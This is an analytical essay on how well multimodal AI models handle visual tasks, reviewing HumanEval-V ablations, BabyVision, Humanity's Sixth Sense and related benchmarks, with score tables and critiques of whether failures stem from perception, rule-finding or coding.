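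Huang and colleagues say they used the benchmark's official metric but don't specify the number of attempts, so their result is only roughly comparable with o1's 40.6%. They also compare their model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and other large systems on many tests, but not on HumanEval-V. Even so, if a model this small can reach 66%, the scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. Those scores are better evidence about the coding argument at the time Zhang and colleagues made it, when models that wrote good code from text failed most of these tasks.

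### Comparison with other visual tests

HumanEval-V might only repeat what other visual benchmarks already measure. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compared 22 models' scores on it with their scores on seven popular benchmarks. One was MMMU, which consists of questions with images from many academic subjects. For this comparison, each model described the diagram and GPT-4o wrote the program, with three attempts per task, so differences in the models' own coding skill had little influence. A selection of the results:

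| Model | MMMU | MathVista | HumanEval-V (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 61.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.6 | 57.5 | 37.3 |
| Pixtral 124B (open-weight) | 64.0 | 69.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2 VL 72B (open-weight) | 64.5 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open-weight) | 60.3 | 57.3 | 11.0 |

Llama 3.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same on MMMU and MathVista, but Gemini solved more than three times as many HumanEval-V tasks. Qwen2 VL had the highest MathVista score of all 22 models, but it scored well below the three proprietary models in the table on HumanEval-V. Someone who looked only at the popular benchmarks would have thought that the best open-weight models had caught up with the proprietary ones.

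Zhang and colleagues describe the correlations between HumanEval-V and the other benchmarks as low, but their own figures don't support this for MMMU. Across the 22 models, the correlation with HumanEval-V works out at about 0.80 for MMMU and 0.64 for MathVista. Two Chameleon models did badly on almost everything, which can inflate a correlation, but without them the figures are 0.79 and 0.52. In the October 2024 version, they reported 0.90 for MMMU and only 0.28 for MathVista.

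With a correlation of 0.80, MMMU scores account for about 64% of the variance in HumanEval-V scores, so HumanEval-V largely fits the pattern from the text benchmarks. The remaining variance includes gaps as large as the one between Llama and Gemini. The developers of open-weight models may have worked harder on the kinds of question that popular benchmarks contain, which would be an example of Epoch AI's "contingent" world, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

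### Other benchmarks that combine images and code

Several other benchmarks test whether a model can turn a picture into code, but they make different demands on its vision. *Omni-I2C*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, requires a model to write code that reproduces 1,130 complex digital graphics. The model has to get the layout and symbols exactly right, since a small misreading or coding error can spoil the whole reconstruction. This is a severe test of perception, but everything the model needs is visible in the picture, so it doesn't have to discover a hidden rule as it does in HumanEval-V.

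*VCode* (2025) has models redraw images as SVG, a format that describes a picture in code as a set of shapes. An evaluator then answers questions about the redrawn picture, and the answers show how much of the original's meaning survived. This requires the model to decide what matters in an image as well as to see it. With VCoder, a system designed for this task, one set of questions gave the following average scores:

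| Evaluator | Original images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 75.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.1 | 54.1 |
| People | 50.4 | 40.6 |

The redrawing lowered scores by between 10 and 17 points, depending on the evaluator. People scored lowest even on the originals, largely because they did badly on questions that required outside knowledge. A VCode score therefore reflects the evaluator's abilities as well as those of the model that wrote the code, which isn't a problem with unit tests.

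Code-Vision is closer to HumanEval-V because the model has to write a program that behaves correctly. (One of its three parts is also called HumanEval-V, but it is a separate set of tasks.) Code-Vision presents each task as a flowchart that shows the algorithm's steps and their order, and the model has to translate the flowchart into code. GPT-4o scored 79.3% pass@1 on Code-Vision's hard problems, compared with 13.0% on the first version of Zhang and colleagues' HumanEval-V.

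The two sets differ in many ways, so the gap could have more than one cause. But GPT-4o could evidently write a program from a picture when the picture set out the procedure. It did much worse when it had to infer the procedure from a few drawn examples, which suggests that this inference was a large part of the difficulty.

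## What the HumanEval-V ablations show

Ablations on HumanEval-V show more clearly why GPT-4o did so badly than a comparison with Code-Vision can. Zhang and colleagues ran several, some on the 108 tasks from 2024 and others on the 253 tasks from 2025.

To pass a task, a model has to read the diagram, work out the rule and write the program. The ablations show fairly clearly that writing the program was not the main difficulty for the strongest models. They don't show whether reading the diagram or working out the rule was harder for those models, because the experiment with the largest effect probably removed both difficulties.

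### Without the image

Without the diagrams, the models passed none of the 253 tasks. That result is compatible with a true pass rate of at most about 1.2%, so the text alone is almost never enough for them to solve a task.

This result is evidence about the benchmark more than the models, because an expert programmer would fail too. One function, for instance, must return "the array at a specified time T", which is too vague to implement without the picture.

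### With a description in words

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested models with human-written descriptions of the diagrams. GPT-4o's pass@1 rose from 13.0% to 45.4%, or from 14 tasks to 49. Zhang and colleagues took such gains as a sign that the models' visual reasoning is limited. But small open-weight models gained little, so vision can't have been their only problem. Even with the diagram described in words, they either couldn't work out what to compute or couldn't write the program.

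The 2025 experiment used a more structured text called a problem specification. In one condition, a model wrote a specification from the diagram, and GPT-4o wrote a program from it. In the other, the model wrote a program from a human-written specification, without seeing the diagram. Within three attempts, GPT-4o passed 40.5% of tasks with its own specifications and 96.5% with human ones. All five proprietary models passed more than 90% with human specifications. Even InternVL 2.5 4B, with only about 4 billion parameters, improved substantially.

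The later comparison is cleaner in one respect, because GPT-4o wrote the program from text both times and the main difference was who had written the text. The 2024 baseline was instead a program written straight from the picture.

### How many failures the text recovered

The two experiments look very different when the gain is expressed as a share of the tasks that GPT-4o had been failing.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
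|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 253 |
| Metric | pass@1 | pass@3 |
| GPT-4o without the human text | 13.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o with the human text | 45.4% | 96.5% |
| Failures recovered | 32.4 of 87.0 points (37%) | 56.0 of 59.5 points (94%) |

This accounting assumes that GPT-4o, when given the text, still solves every task it had solved without it. If it lost some of those tasks, it must have recovered more failures than the net gain shows. In the extreme case, where it lost all of them, the 2024 share would be 45.4 of 87.0 points, or 52%. The 2025 share could be anywhere from 94% to 100%, so the assumption can't explain the gap between the two years.

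The 2025 baseline is also slightly uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that test at four sampling temperatures, GPT-4o scored between 42.2% and 44.9% from its own specifications, rather than the original 40.5%. The highest of these scores still gives a recovery of about 94%.

The number of attempts matters more. If GPT-4o had a 45.4% chance of solving each task in 2024, three independent attempts would have raised its score to about 84% with no change to the descriptions. The real figure would have been lower, because some tasks are out of reach however often a model tries, but the extra attempts could still explain a good part of the jump from 37% to 94%. The tasks and the version of GPT-4o also changed, but the content of the text is the most likely main cause.

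### The specification may give away the rule

The 2024 text described the diagrams. A 2025 specification has three parts: a restatement of the problem, a list of "Visual Facts" and a list of "Visual Patterns". In the instructions for models, the facts are what a model observes directly in the image, and the patterns are the operations, transformations, conditions and so on "inferred from these facts". This is nearly the distinction between perception and visual reasoning. A complete specification in this format would state the rule the model was supposed to discover.

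It seems very likely that most of the human specifications stated the rule. The error cases in the appendix reproduce only specifications written by models, so the evidence is indirect and comes from the format and from how the researchers used the human texts. They used them as the reference for judging whether a model had understood a diagram's patterns and transformations, and a text that left out the rule would be no use for this. The instructions to the judge also describe a specification as an analysis that provides "problem-solving instructions".

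In the grid-shrinking task, for example, a plain description might list the numbers in the large and small grids. The reader would still have to notice that each number in the small grid is the smallest in its block of the large one. If a specification included that rule, the remaining coding would be about as hard as an ordinary HumanEval problem.

Stating the rule also removes most of the need for perception. The finished function will run on other grids, and the numbers in the drawing are only examples for inferring the rule, so someone who already knows the rule can ignore them. The 2025 ablation therefore probably removed perception and rule-finding together, and nobody can tell how much of the 94% to attribute to each.

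Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-4o's lost score came from failing to see the diagram and how much from failing to find the rule. GPT-4o lost 87.0 points in 2024, and the description recovered 32.4 of them. If specifications like those of 2025 had raised its score to 96.5% on the same tasks, they would have recovered another 51.1 points, leaving 3.5 for coding errors and faulty texts. That would make finding the rule a bigger obstacle than seeing the diagram. But the 51.1 points also include the benefit of two extra attempts and of information missing from the 2024 descriptions, so the estimate for rule-finding is probably too high.

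The 96.5% figure is much better evidence about coding. Once a person had studied the diagram and described the result in words, GPT-4o almost always wrote a working program. HumanEval's docstrings also normally describe what to compute, so a model can do very well on such a benchmark while being poor at working out what to compute, at least from a picture. Premise 2 of the coding argument, that correct programs require reasoning through several steps, may still be true of these tasks, but they require only one kind of reasoning.

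### Right facts, wrong rule

Some of the published failures show a model reading a diagram correctly and then drawing the wrong conclusion. One task involves a stack of lettered blocks and a list of operations, each of which names a position in the stack, counting from zero at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded three examples from the picture:

| Blocks at the start | Operations | Blocks at the end |
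|---|---|---|
| B, A | 1 | A, B |
| C, B, A | 1 | B, C, A |
| D, C, B, A | 3, 1, 3 | B, D, A, C |

An operation moves the named block to the top, and the blocks that were above it each move down one place. Claude concluded that it swaps the named block with the one above it. Both rules fit the first two rows. On the third row, the correct rule takes the stack through A, D, C, B and D, A, C, B to B, D, A, C, as Claude had recorded in its notes. Claude's rule instead ends with C, D, B, A.

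Claude made a similar error with a list that grows over time. The picture shows two numbers at time 0, four at time 1, six at time 2 and eight at time 3. Claude copied out the rows correctly but then wrote that the list doubles in length at every step, which would make eight numbers at time 2 instead of the six it had copied.

In a third case, the picture shows two stacks of numbers and a value labelled "diff". The stacks start as 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5, 4, 2, 1, with a diff of 2, which is the difference between their totals, 10 and 12. Claude interpreted diff as the difference between the top numbers, 4 and 5, and kept this interpretation even after writing down both the displayed value of 2 and its own answer of 1.

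In these cases, a description limited to the facts would have added little to what Claude had already written down, so that kind of text replacement might not have helped. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common this pattern is.

Other published failures have different causes. One task is to read a table of numbers in a spiral, following arrows in a diagram that start in the bottom-left corner. OpenAI's o1 described a clockwise path from the top-left corner, as in the standard version of this exercise. For a table with the rows 1 2, 3 4, 5 6 and 7 8, the correct answer is 7, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, but o1's program would return 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 5, 3. As with the lines on a circle, o1 may have misread the picture or relied on a familiar problem. On a different task, Pixtral 124B listed calculations that weren't in the diagram.

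Models also make plain coding mistakes. On the growing-list task, QVQ got the length of each row right, but its program repeated the numbers too few times, so at time 1 it returned two numbers instead of four.

### Ratings of perception and comprehension

To see which kind of error was more common, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the models' specifications with the human ones. It rated each from 1 to 3 on three scales. One covered basic perception, one covered comprehension of things like patterns and transformations, and one covered clear expression without invented details. These are GPT-4o's average ratings for its own specifications:

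| | Perception | Comprehension | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it passed | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| All tasks | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that GPT-4o saw the diagrams well but understood them poorly. Zhang and colleagues consider the passed tasks' scores only minimally different from the average, but that average includes the passed tasks. If about 40% of the specifications led to a pass, the ones that failed must have averaged roughly 2.7 for perception and 1.3 for comprehension. Those averages are about 0.2 and 0.7 points lower than for the specifications that passed, which again suggests that the difficulty lay in understanding the rule.

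The ratings are not reliable enough to be conclusive. Even specifications that led to a correct program averaged only 2.0 for comprehension and 1.3 for clarity. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judge compared them too rigidly with the human text, and they prefer pass rates. The instruction to identify the fundamental error in each specification may partly explain the low scores, because it assumes there is one. GPT-4o was also rating its own work, and it may miss the kinds of mistake it makes.

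The high marks for perception are also hard to reconcile with the journal article, where Zhang and colleagues report that models frequently misinterpret or make up visual details. But that finding covers 27 models, many of them much weaker than GPT-4o, and perception may have been a serious problem for the weaker models and a smaller one for the best.

### How much of the failure is weak coding

The human specifications largely rule out weak coding as an explanation for the proprietary models' failures. Weak coding was a more serious possibility for open-weight models in 2024, because the training that joins a vision encoder to a language model might damage the language model's existing skills.

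Zhang and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with extra tests from EvalPlus. It has no images, so a multimodal model and the language model it was built on can attempt the same problems. InternVL-2 40B scored 38.4%, while its underlying language model scored 66.5%. A model that has lost so much coding skill will fail some diagram tasks even when it understands the diagram.

Zhang and colleagues use the word "consistently" for the decline, but two of the nine models they tested improved, so adding vision doesn't necessarily make a model worse at coding. A more likely cause is the further training, which may contain a lot of captions and photographs and very little code. To check, researchers could give the same language model an equal amount of further training on text alone, or keep the images and add more code. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the experiment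 why some multimodal models of 2024 were poor at coding.

The 2025 comparison of 22 models avoids this problem, because GPT-4o wrote all the programs and could pass nearly every task when given a good specification. The large gaps between models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, must therefore come mostly from differences in how well they read and explained the diagrams.

Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight code model, produced scores that correlated almost perfectly with the original ones, so the ranking evidently doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. A correlation can't show whether all the scores rose or fell together, but that matters little for comparing models.

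This method has its own weakness, because a model may recognise more in a diagram than it can describe, just as a person can often recognise a spiral at once and still describe it badly. When a specification leads to a wrong program, the model may have missed something in the diagram, or it may only have described it poorly. Factual questions about each diagram, such as which number the first arrow starts from, would help to tell these apart.

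### Many attempts

A model with a low pass@1 score may still be able to solve tasks that it usually fails. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by sampling many more programs. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 74.3% pass@100, about twice its 36.8% on a single attempt. On the 2024 tasks, GPT-4o went from 13.0% with one attempt to 53.7% with 100 and 68.5% with 1,000. The last two figures are higher than the 45.4% it reached in one attempt with a human description. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models can solve a significant share of the tasks.

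Whether this counts as ability depends on how the model succeeded. A task that a model solves in 1% of tries has a 63% chance of counting as solved at pass@100. In the spiral task, guessing might be enough. A spiral can start in one of four corners and turn in one of two directions, which makes eight possibilities. A model that ignored the arrows and picked one at random would succeed within ten attempts 74% of the time, and within a hundred almost always.

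Some of the results suggest that guessing solves few tasks. Eleven open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters also had 100 attempts at each of the 2024 tasks, and none solved more than 14.8%. They had as many chances to guess as GPT-4o, although they were weaker programmers and may have written faulty code for some correct guesses. None of the 19 models solved the task about two lines on a circle in 20 attempts.

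A better control would repeat the no-image test with 100 attempts per task. If Claude still passed almost nothing, its 74.3% would have to come from information in the diagrams, even if it used that information unreliably. If it passed 20% or 30%, a good part of the apparent latent ability would be guesswork.

### Feedback from failed tests

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let a model revise its answer whenever the program failed. The model received the error messages, or the inputs and expected outputs of the tests it had failed, along with its previous analysis and the diagram. After four rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 55.3%. More capable models generally gained more.

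Zhang and colleagues examined the corrected programs and attributed about 90% of the corrections to a better understanding of the diagram and the task. The other 10% fixed special cases that the tests had revealed. The researchers found no programs that stored the expected answers.

Each failed test gives the model a worked example of the rule in text, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the models had looked at the picture more carefully. In the block task, one test starts with C, B, D, A and applies operations 1, 3 and 2. The expected result is C, A, B, D, but Claude's swapping rule gives B, A, C, D. From the feedback, Claude would learn that its rule was wrong and have another example from which it could find the right one without returning to the image.

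The gain might therefore come from a second look at the diagram, from the extra examples, or from having up to five attempts instead of the one allowed for the headline score. Researchers could separate these by telling some models only that they had failed and giving others the examples without the diagram. Having another group make five independent attempts would show how much of the gain comes from trying again. Whatever the source, the result suggests that Claude could find some of the rules once something alerted it to a mistake. In the published cases, Claude had written down evidence against its own rule but hadn't used that evidence to check the rule.

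### The missing control

The most useful addition would be a description that gives all the facts in a diagram but not the rule. GPT-4o, or preferably a current model, would attempt the same 253 tasks from the image, from the facts alone and from the full specification, with the same number of attempts each time. The gain from the image to the facts would estimate how much of the difficulty is in perception, and the further gain from the facts to the specification how much is in finding the rule. Any remaining failures would mostly be due to coding. *Seeing vs. Counting*, a November 2026 paper on network diagrams, includes a similar control, in which replacing the picture with an exact list of the connections raises Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 91% to 98%.

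Testing models on the facts alone might require little new work for HumanEval-V. If the human specifications list facts and patterns under separate headings, as the models' specifications do, researchers could delete the patterns and run the test again. They would have to check the remaining facts, because the choice of which ones to mention can reveal part of the answer. A writer who knows that two lines will meet outside the circle may describe their angles and leave out their colours. The list of facts should therefore include irrelevant details too.

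Some diagrams are also easier to describe in words than others. A row of numbers loses almost nothing when typed out, but a pattern that is obvious in a drawing of a spiral may be hard to find in a list of coordinates. A low score from the facts alone could therefore be due to an awkward description. Having people attempt the tasks from the same lists could show where this happens.

If a model passed nearly everything from the facts alone, its failures on HumanEval-V would come from misreading the images, and would be little evidence against the claim that coding skill reflects general reasoning. If it did hardly better than with the image, it would be failing to find simple rules with all the evidence given in words, even though it could program them once someone explained them. That would count directly against premise 4, that the abilities behind a passing program are general. The 45.4%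 from 2024 and Claude's mistakes with the blocks are weak evidence for the second outcome in the models of that time.

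## Where current multimodal models fail on visual tasks

The HumanEval-V ablations don't show whether GPT-4o misread the diagrams or failed to find the rules in them, and GPT-4o is now an old model. In 2026 tests of much newer models, the leading ones still fail many visual tasks most people find easy. They have become much better at puzzles whose answer is visible in the picture, especially when they can write code to examine it, but they remain well behind people at judging what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones.

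### Seeing, reasoning and using

A model shown a picture of a pig with a fifth leg edited in might say that the pig has four legs. It may have missed the extra leg, seen every leg but miscounted, or registered five legs but given the number pigs usually have. The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, but a sharper vision encoder would help only in the first.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, try to tell these cases apart by asking the model extra questions, without access to its inner workings. Their pictures of edited animals come from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, a 2025 benchmark by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues that alters images of familiar things to contradict common knowledge.

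A localisation probe tests whether the model sees the legs by asking it to draw a box around each one. The model passes if the number of boxes matches the true number of legs. A model could answer "four" from memory, but it has to place each box somewhere in the picture.

The reasoning test replaces the picture with a sentence that names the animal, mentions that the image was edited and states the number of legs.

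To test whether the model uses what it sees, they show it a counterfactual pair, the edited pig and the original, with the same question about each. If the model draws five boxes on one and four on the other, its answers ought to differ too. The rate of use is

use = P(the two answers differ | the two sets of boxes differ)

If the boxes differed on 100 pairs and the answers differed on 11 of those, the rate would be 11%. Any habit of saying "four" applies equally to both pictures, and computing the rate doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

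Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, answered 4.2% of the questions correctly from the edited pictures and 100% from the sentences. The 100% shows that the wording of the questions wasn't the obstacle. It doesn't show that the model reasons perfectly and only its vision is at fault, because the sentence contains the answer and the model just has to copy out a number. Counting a few legs also takes very little reasoning. HumanEval-V's specifications have a milder form of the same problem, since they probably stated the rule that the model was supposed to find.

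Qwen drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the edited pictures, but both its boxes and its answer were right for only 2.1%. So even when it had boxed every leg, it gave the wrong count about 93% of the time. When its boxes differed between the edited picture and the original, its answers differed in only 10.9% of cases, compared with 92.2% for ordinary photographs from which an editor had removed an object. Qwen usually uses what it has located when it answers, but rarely does so when the picture contradicts a strong expectation.

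Ding and colleagues also gave Qwen its own boxes before the question. Its rate of use rose to 60.9%, and at a higher image resolution its accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. Giving a model its own boxes only helps if the boxes are right. InternVL3.5-8B, a similar model, usually boxed the wrong number of legs, and its accuracy fell slightly.

One of their controls casts doubt on a common kind of ablation. When they replaced each picture with a plain grey one, 94.6% of Qwen's answers changed, which would normally suggest that the model was relying on the picture. It was, but apparently as a cue for the familiar count, such as "four" for a pig. Qwen gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited pictures when it could see them and for only 16.6% with no image. Something similar may have happened with HumanEval-V's circle task, where models assumed the familiar clockwise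 numbering. A model that scores zero without the diagrams must depend on them, but it may still ignore details that determine the answer.

On other tasks, models fail at other stages. Ding and colleagues either gave Qwen more visual detail (at least 1,024 visual tokens instead of at most 256) or let it reason step by step and took a vote among five attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

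| Task | Default | More image detail | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects in large photographs | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Geometry problems with figures | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 |
| Edited pictures | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The main difficulty with the small objects was seeing them, while with the geometry problems it was mostly reasoning. Given a whole geometry problem in words, Qwen scored 75.9% with step-by-step reasoning, only slightly above its 72.5% with the figure. Neither remedy helped much with the edited pictures.

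The localisation probe also has a weakness, because drawing accurate boxes is a separate skill from seeing. At the higher resolution, InternVL answered 69.6% of the questions about small objects correctly but boxed the right object in only 2.1% of them. It scored 35.1% without the image, so it must have seen many objects that it couldn't box. The method attributes 69.3% of Qwen's answers on the edited pictures to errors of seeing and 26.5% to the model not using evidence it saw. The 69.3% figure could well be too high.

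Both models are also small. Ding and colleagues repeated the pair test on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen and found a 19.6% rate of use, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models. But the results don't show how often it affects systems like GPT-6 Astra.

### Puzzles for young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on pictures with no tricks in them. Its 388 items, of 22 types, are based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. An item might ask which of three tangled lines leads from an apple core to a bin, which piece fills a gap, or how many cubes are in a stack. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the models, with 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Sixteen adults, all graduates, averaged 94.1%.

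Most of the items test perception, but some require visual reasoning, such as working out how many cubes are hidden behind others or what comes next in a pattern. Scores varied widely by item type.

| Type of item | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Find the one that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 |
| Count the cubes in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
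| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |

GPT-5.2 did best on the items about patterns and worst on those about fine detail. There is weak evidence of the opposite for GPT-4o on HumanEval-V, where it struggled more with rules than with details. However, the pattern items are multiple-choice, which makes them easier to guess, and both models still scored far below adults on them.

BabyVision's comparison with children rests on much less evidence. Chen, Xie and colleagues gave 20 of the items to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children per age group, all from one school. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most other models scored below the three-year-olds. These gaps are rough because each of the 20 items is worth five points. In *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 5,346 samples. They reported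 96% for five-year-olds and 52% for the best small model they had tuned for the purpose, but their models date from the time of GPT-4o.

Chen, Xie and colleagues blame the failures on a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models translate a picture into words before reasoning about it and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. On the puzzle with the bins, for example, Gemini described each line's path in words and mixed up two lines where they crossed.

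Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because the language model receives a picture as vectors and not as words. Ding and colleagues also found that Qwen solved 72.5% of the geometry problems from the figure but only 60.3% from its own written description of the figure. The model was evidently using something in the image that its description left out. (It wrote the description before seeing the question, so it may have omitted details that it could have put into words.)

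Reasoning in words may be a poor way to follow a line through a tangle, which is a weaker and more plausible version of the claim. When Chen, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 practice puzzles by reinforcement learning, its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Drawing the answer did not work well either. On a version of the test for image generators, the best model solved 18.3% of the puzzles and none of the mazes.

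### What changed during 2026

BabyVision's headline figures are out of date. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has published newer scores for its own and its competitors' models in *Kimi K2.6*, a model card from April 2026, and *Kimi K3*, from July. Some of these scores come from models that could write and run Python while working on the puzzles.

| Model | Card | Without Python | With Python |
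|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 14.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | – | 81.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | – | 90.5 |

July's best model scored within four points of the adults when it could use Python. The top score without Python rose only from 49.7% to 51.6% between January and April. The July card gives no scores without Python, so we can't tell how much of the later improvement came from better vision and how much from better use of the tool. BabyVision had also been public for half a year by July, so developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

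Moonshot doesn't describe what the programs did. Presumably they enlarged parts of the picture, compared regions pixel by pixel or traced lines. Kimi K2.5, an older model, gained only four points from the tool, while GPT-5.4 gained 30.

These gains make it harder to treat coding and vision as separate abilities. A model that can't follow a line by looking can write a program that follows it, so programming skill makes up for part of the weakness in vision. This supports the coding argument, because coding ability helps with a task that has nothing to do with software. It also means that a BabyVision score with Python measures a mixture of vision and programming, whereas the adults solved the puzzles by looking at them.

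### What a scene implies

Programs that examine pixels should be less useful when the answer isn't in the picture. Guo, Gu and colleagues (October 2026) built the benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense* to collect such tasks, and rejected any whose answer became obvious when someone enlarged the right part of the image. They kept 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with video clips. In one, the model has to say whether the letter T on a shop sign would land on a nearby stop sign if it fell straight down. In another, it sees a robot lying upside down and has to say what would need to happen before the robot could move by itself. Models answer in their own words. Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against criteria written by people, and the answer has to meet all of them.

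GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of 25 models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41.6%. Twenty people working under the same conditions scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra did worst on tasks about people's intentions and social roles, scoring 46.1%, but the human participants also found those tasks harder than average.

Without the images and clips, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, and most of its correct answers were on questions with two possible answers. This probably slightly understates how well a model can do without the visuals, because the instructions for this control told the model not to guess, and a model that always guessed would score higher.

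Video could also put models at a disadvantage, since many receive a limited number of still frames from clips up to 28 minutes long. GPT-6 Astra's score on the clips rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 51.7% with 500. But it scored only 55.6% on the single images, where people scored 94.1%, so missing frames can't explain most of the gap between the model and people.

Four of the models also appear on Moonshot's July card, which allows a rough comparison with coding. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks.

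| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BabyVision with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 88.9 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |

The scores in the last column are low, even though the first two columns would lead a reader to expect these models to handle pictures well in general. Strict grading doesn't explain the low scores, because more than 70% of the tasks have a single criterion. A lack of tools doesn't explain them either. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.4% without tools and still only 35.8% as an agent that could run programs on the images.

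Newer models do much better, however. OpenAI's best score rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a separate line of models, so it is fairer to compare Sol models with each other. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, hardly any improvement, and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored 46.6%. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 23.5% (version 4.8) to 30.5% (version 5) and 44.6% (version 5.5). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were both on Moonshot's card in July, so most of this progress took only a few months, and it would be rash to treat 53.6% as a limit.

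### Perception or inference

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by their main cause. They attributed 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to reasoning. These shares depend heavily on where the boundaries between the categories are drawn, so they are weak evidence that current models reason well but perceive poorly.

| Cause of failure | Share (%) | Category |
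|---|---|---|
| Took an object, person or role for another | 19.9 | Perception |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2 | Perception |
| Misread which way something faces | 12.0 | Perception |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1 | Perception |
| Missed the decisive cue | 21.3 | Latent inference |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9 | Latent inference |
| Misread a hidden quantity from its traces | 7.4 | Latent inference |
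| Misread intentions, feelings or relationships | 4.4 | Latent inference |
| Drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5.3 | Reasoning |

If visual reasoning means inferring something the image doesn't show, it includes nearly everything under latent inference. By that definition, faulty reasoning of some kind caused about 46% of the failures, not 5%.

Several of the causes could also go in a different category, so the same labels can support quite different conclusions. A model that misses the decisive cue may not have seen it, and moving that cause to perception would raise perception's share to about 75%. But a flat picture doesn't explicitly show depth or distance, so errors about fit and alignment could count as failures of inference. Moving only those two causes to inference would cut perception's share to about 32%.

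The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, apparently without the image, and that often isn't enough information. GPT-6 Sol answered the robot question by saying that the robot would need power and a program to turn its wheels. The model may not have detected that the robot was upside down, or it may have detected this but not inferred why it mattered, which Ding and colleagues would call a failure of use. Guo and colleagues have no category for evidence that a model detected but didn't use.

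The errors are reportedly systematic. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. But the labelling model was given the question, and when a question asks whether something fits, the model will tend to label the error as misjudged size, whatever actually went wrong.

Researchers could settle many of these cases with a follow-up question, such as asking GPT-6 Sol which way up the robot is. A correct answer would rule out a perception failure. This would be a simple version of the localisation probe, and it would work for the largest models because it needs no access to their internals.

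### Tools and longer reasoning

Guo and colleagues tested whether models do better when they can inspect the pictures more closely. They ran four models on 388 of the tasks inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents can crop and enlarge an image, extract frames from a clip and measure positions.

| Agent | Model | Model alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
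| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2 | 57.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 59.3 |

All four improved, but the best result was still more than 30 points below the human score on the full set. The models that made large gains with Claude Code also did 12 to 14 times as much reasoning as they did alone, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. Giving the models the same amount of reasoning without tools would show how much of the gain came from the tools.

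In one successful case, Claude Opus 5 had to judge from a 30-second clip which team had probably won a rugby match. Alone, it chose the losing side in all three attempts. As an agent, it extracted frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged them and gave the right answer. Several of the winners had raised their arms, a clue that was easy to miss at normal size.

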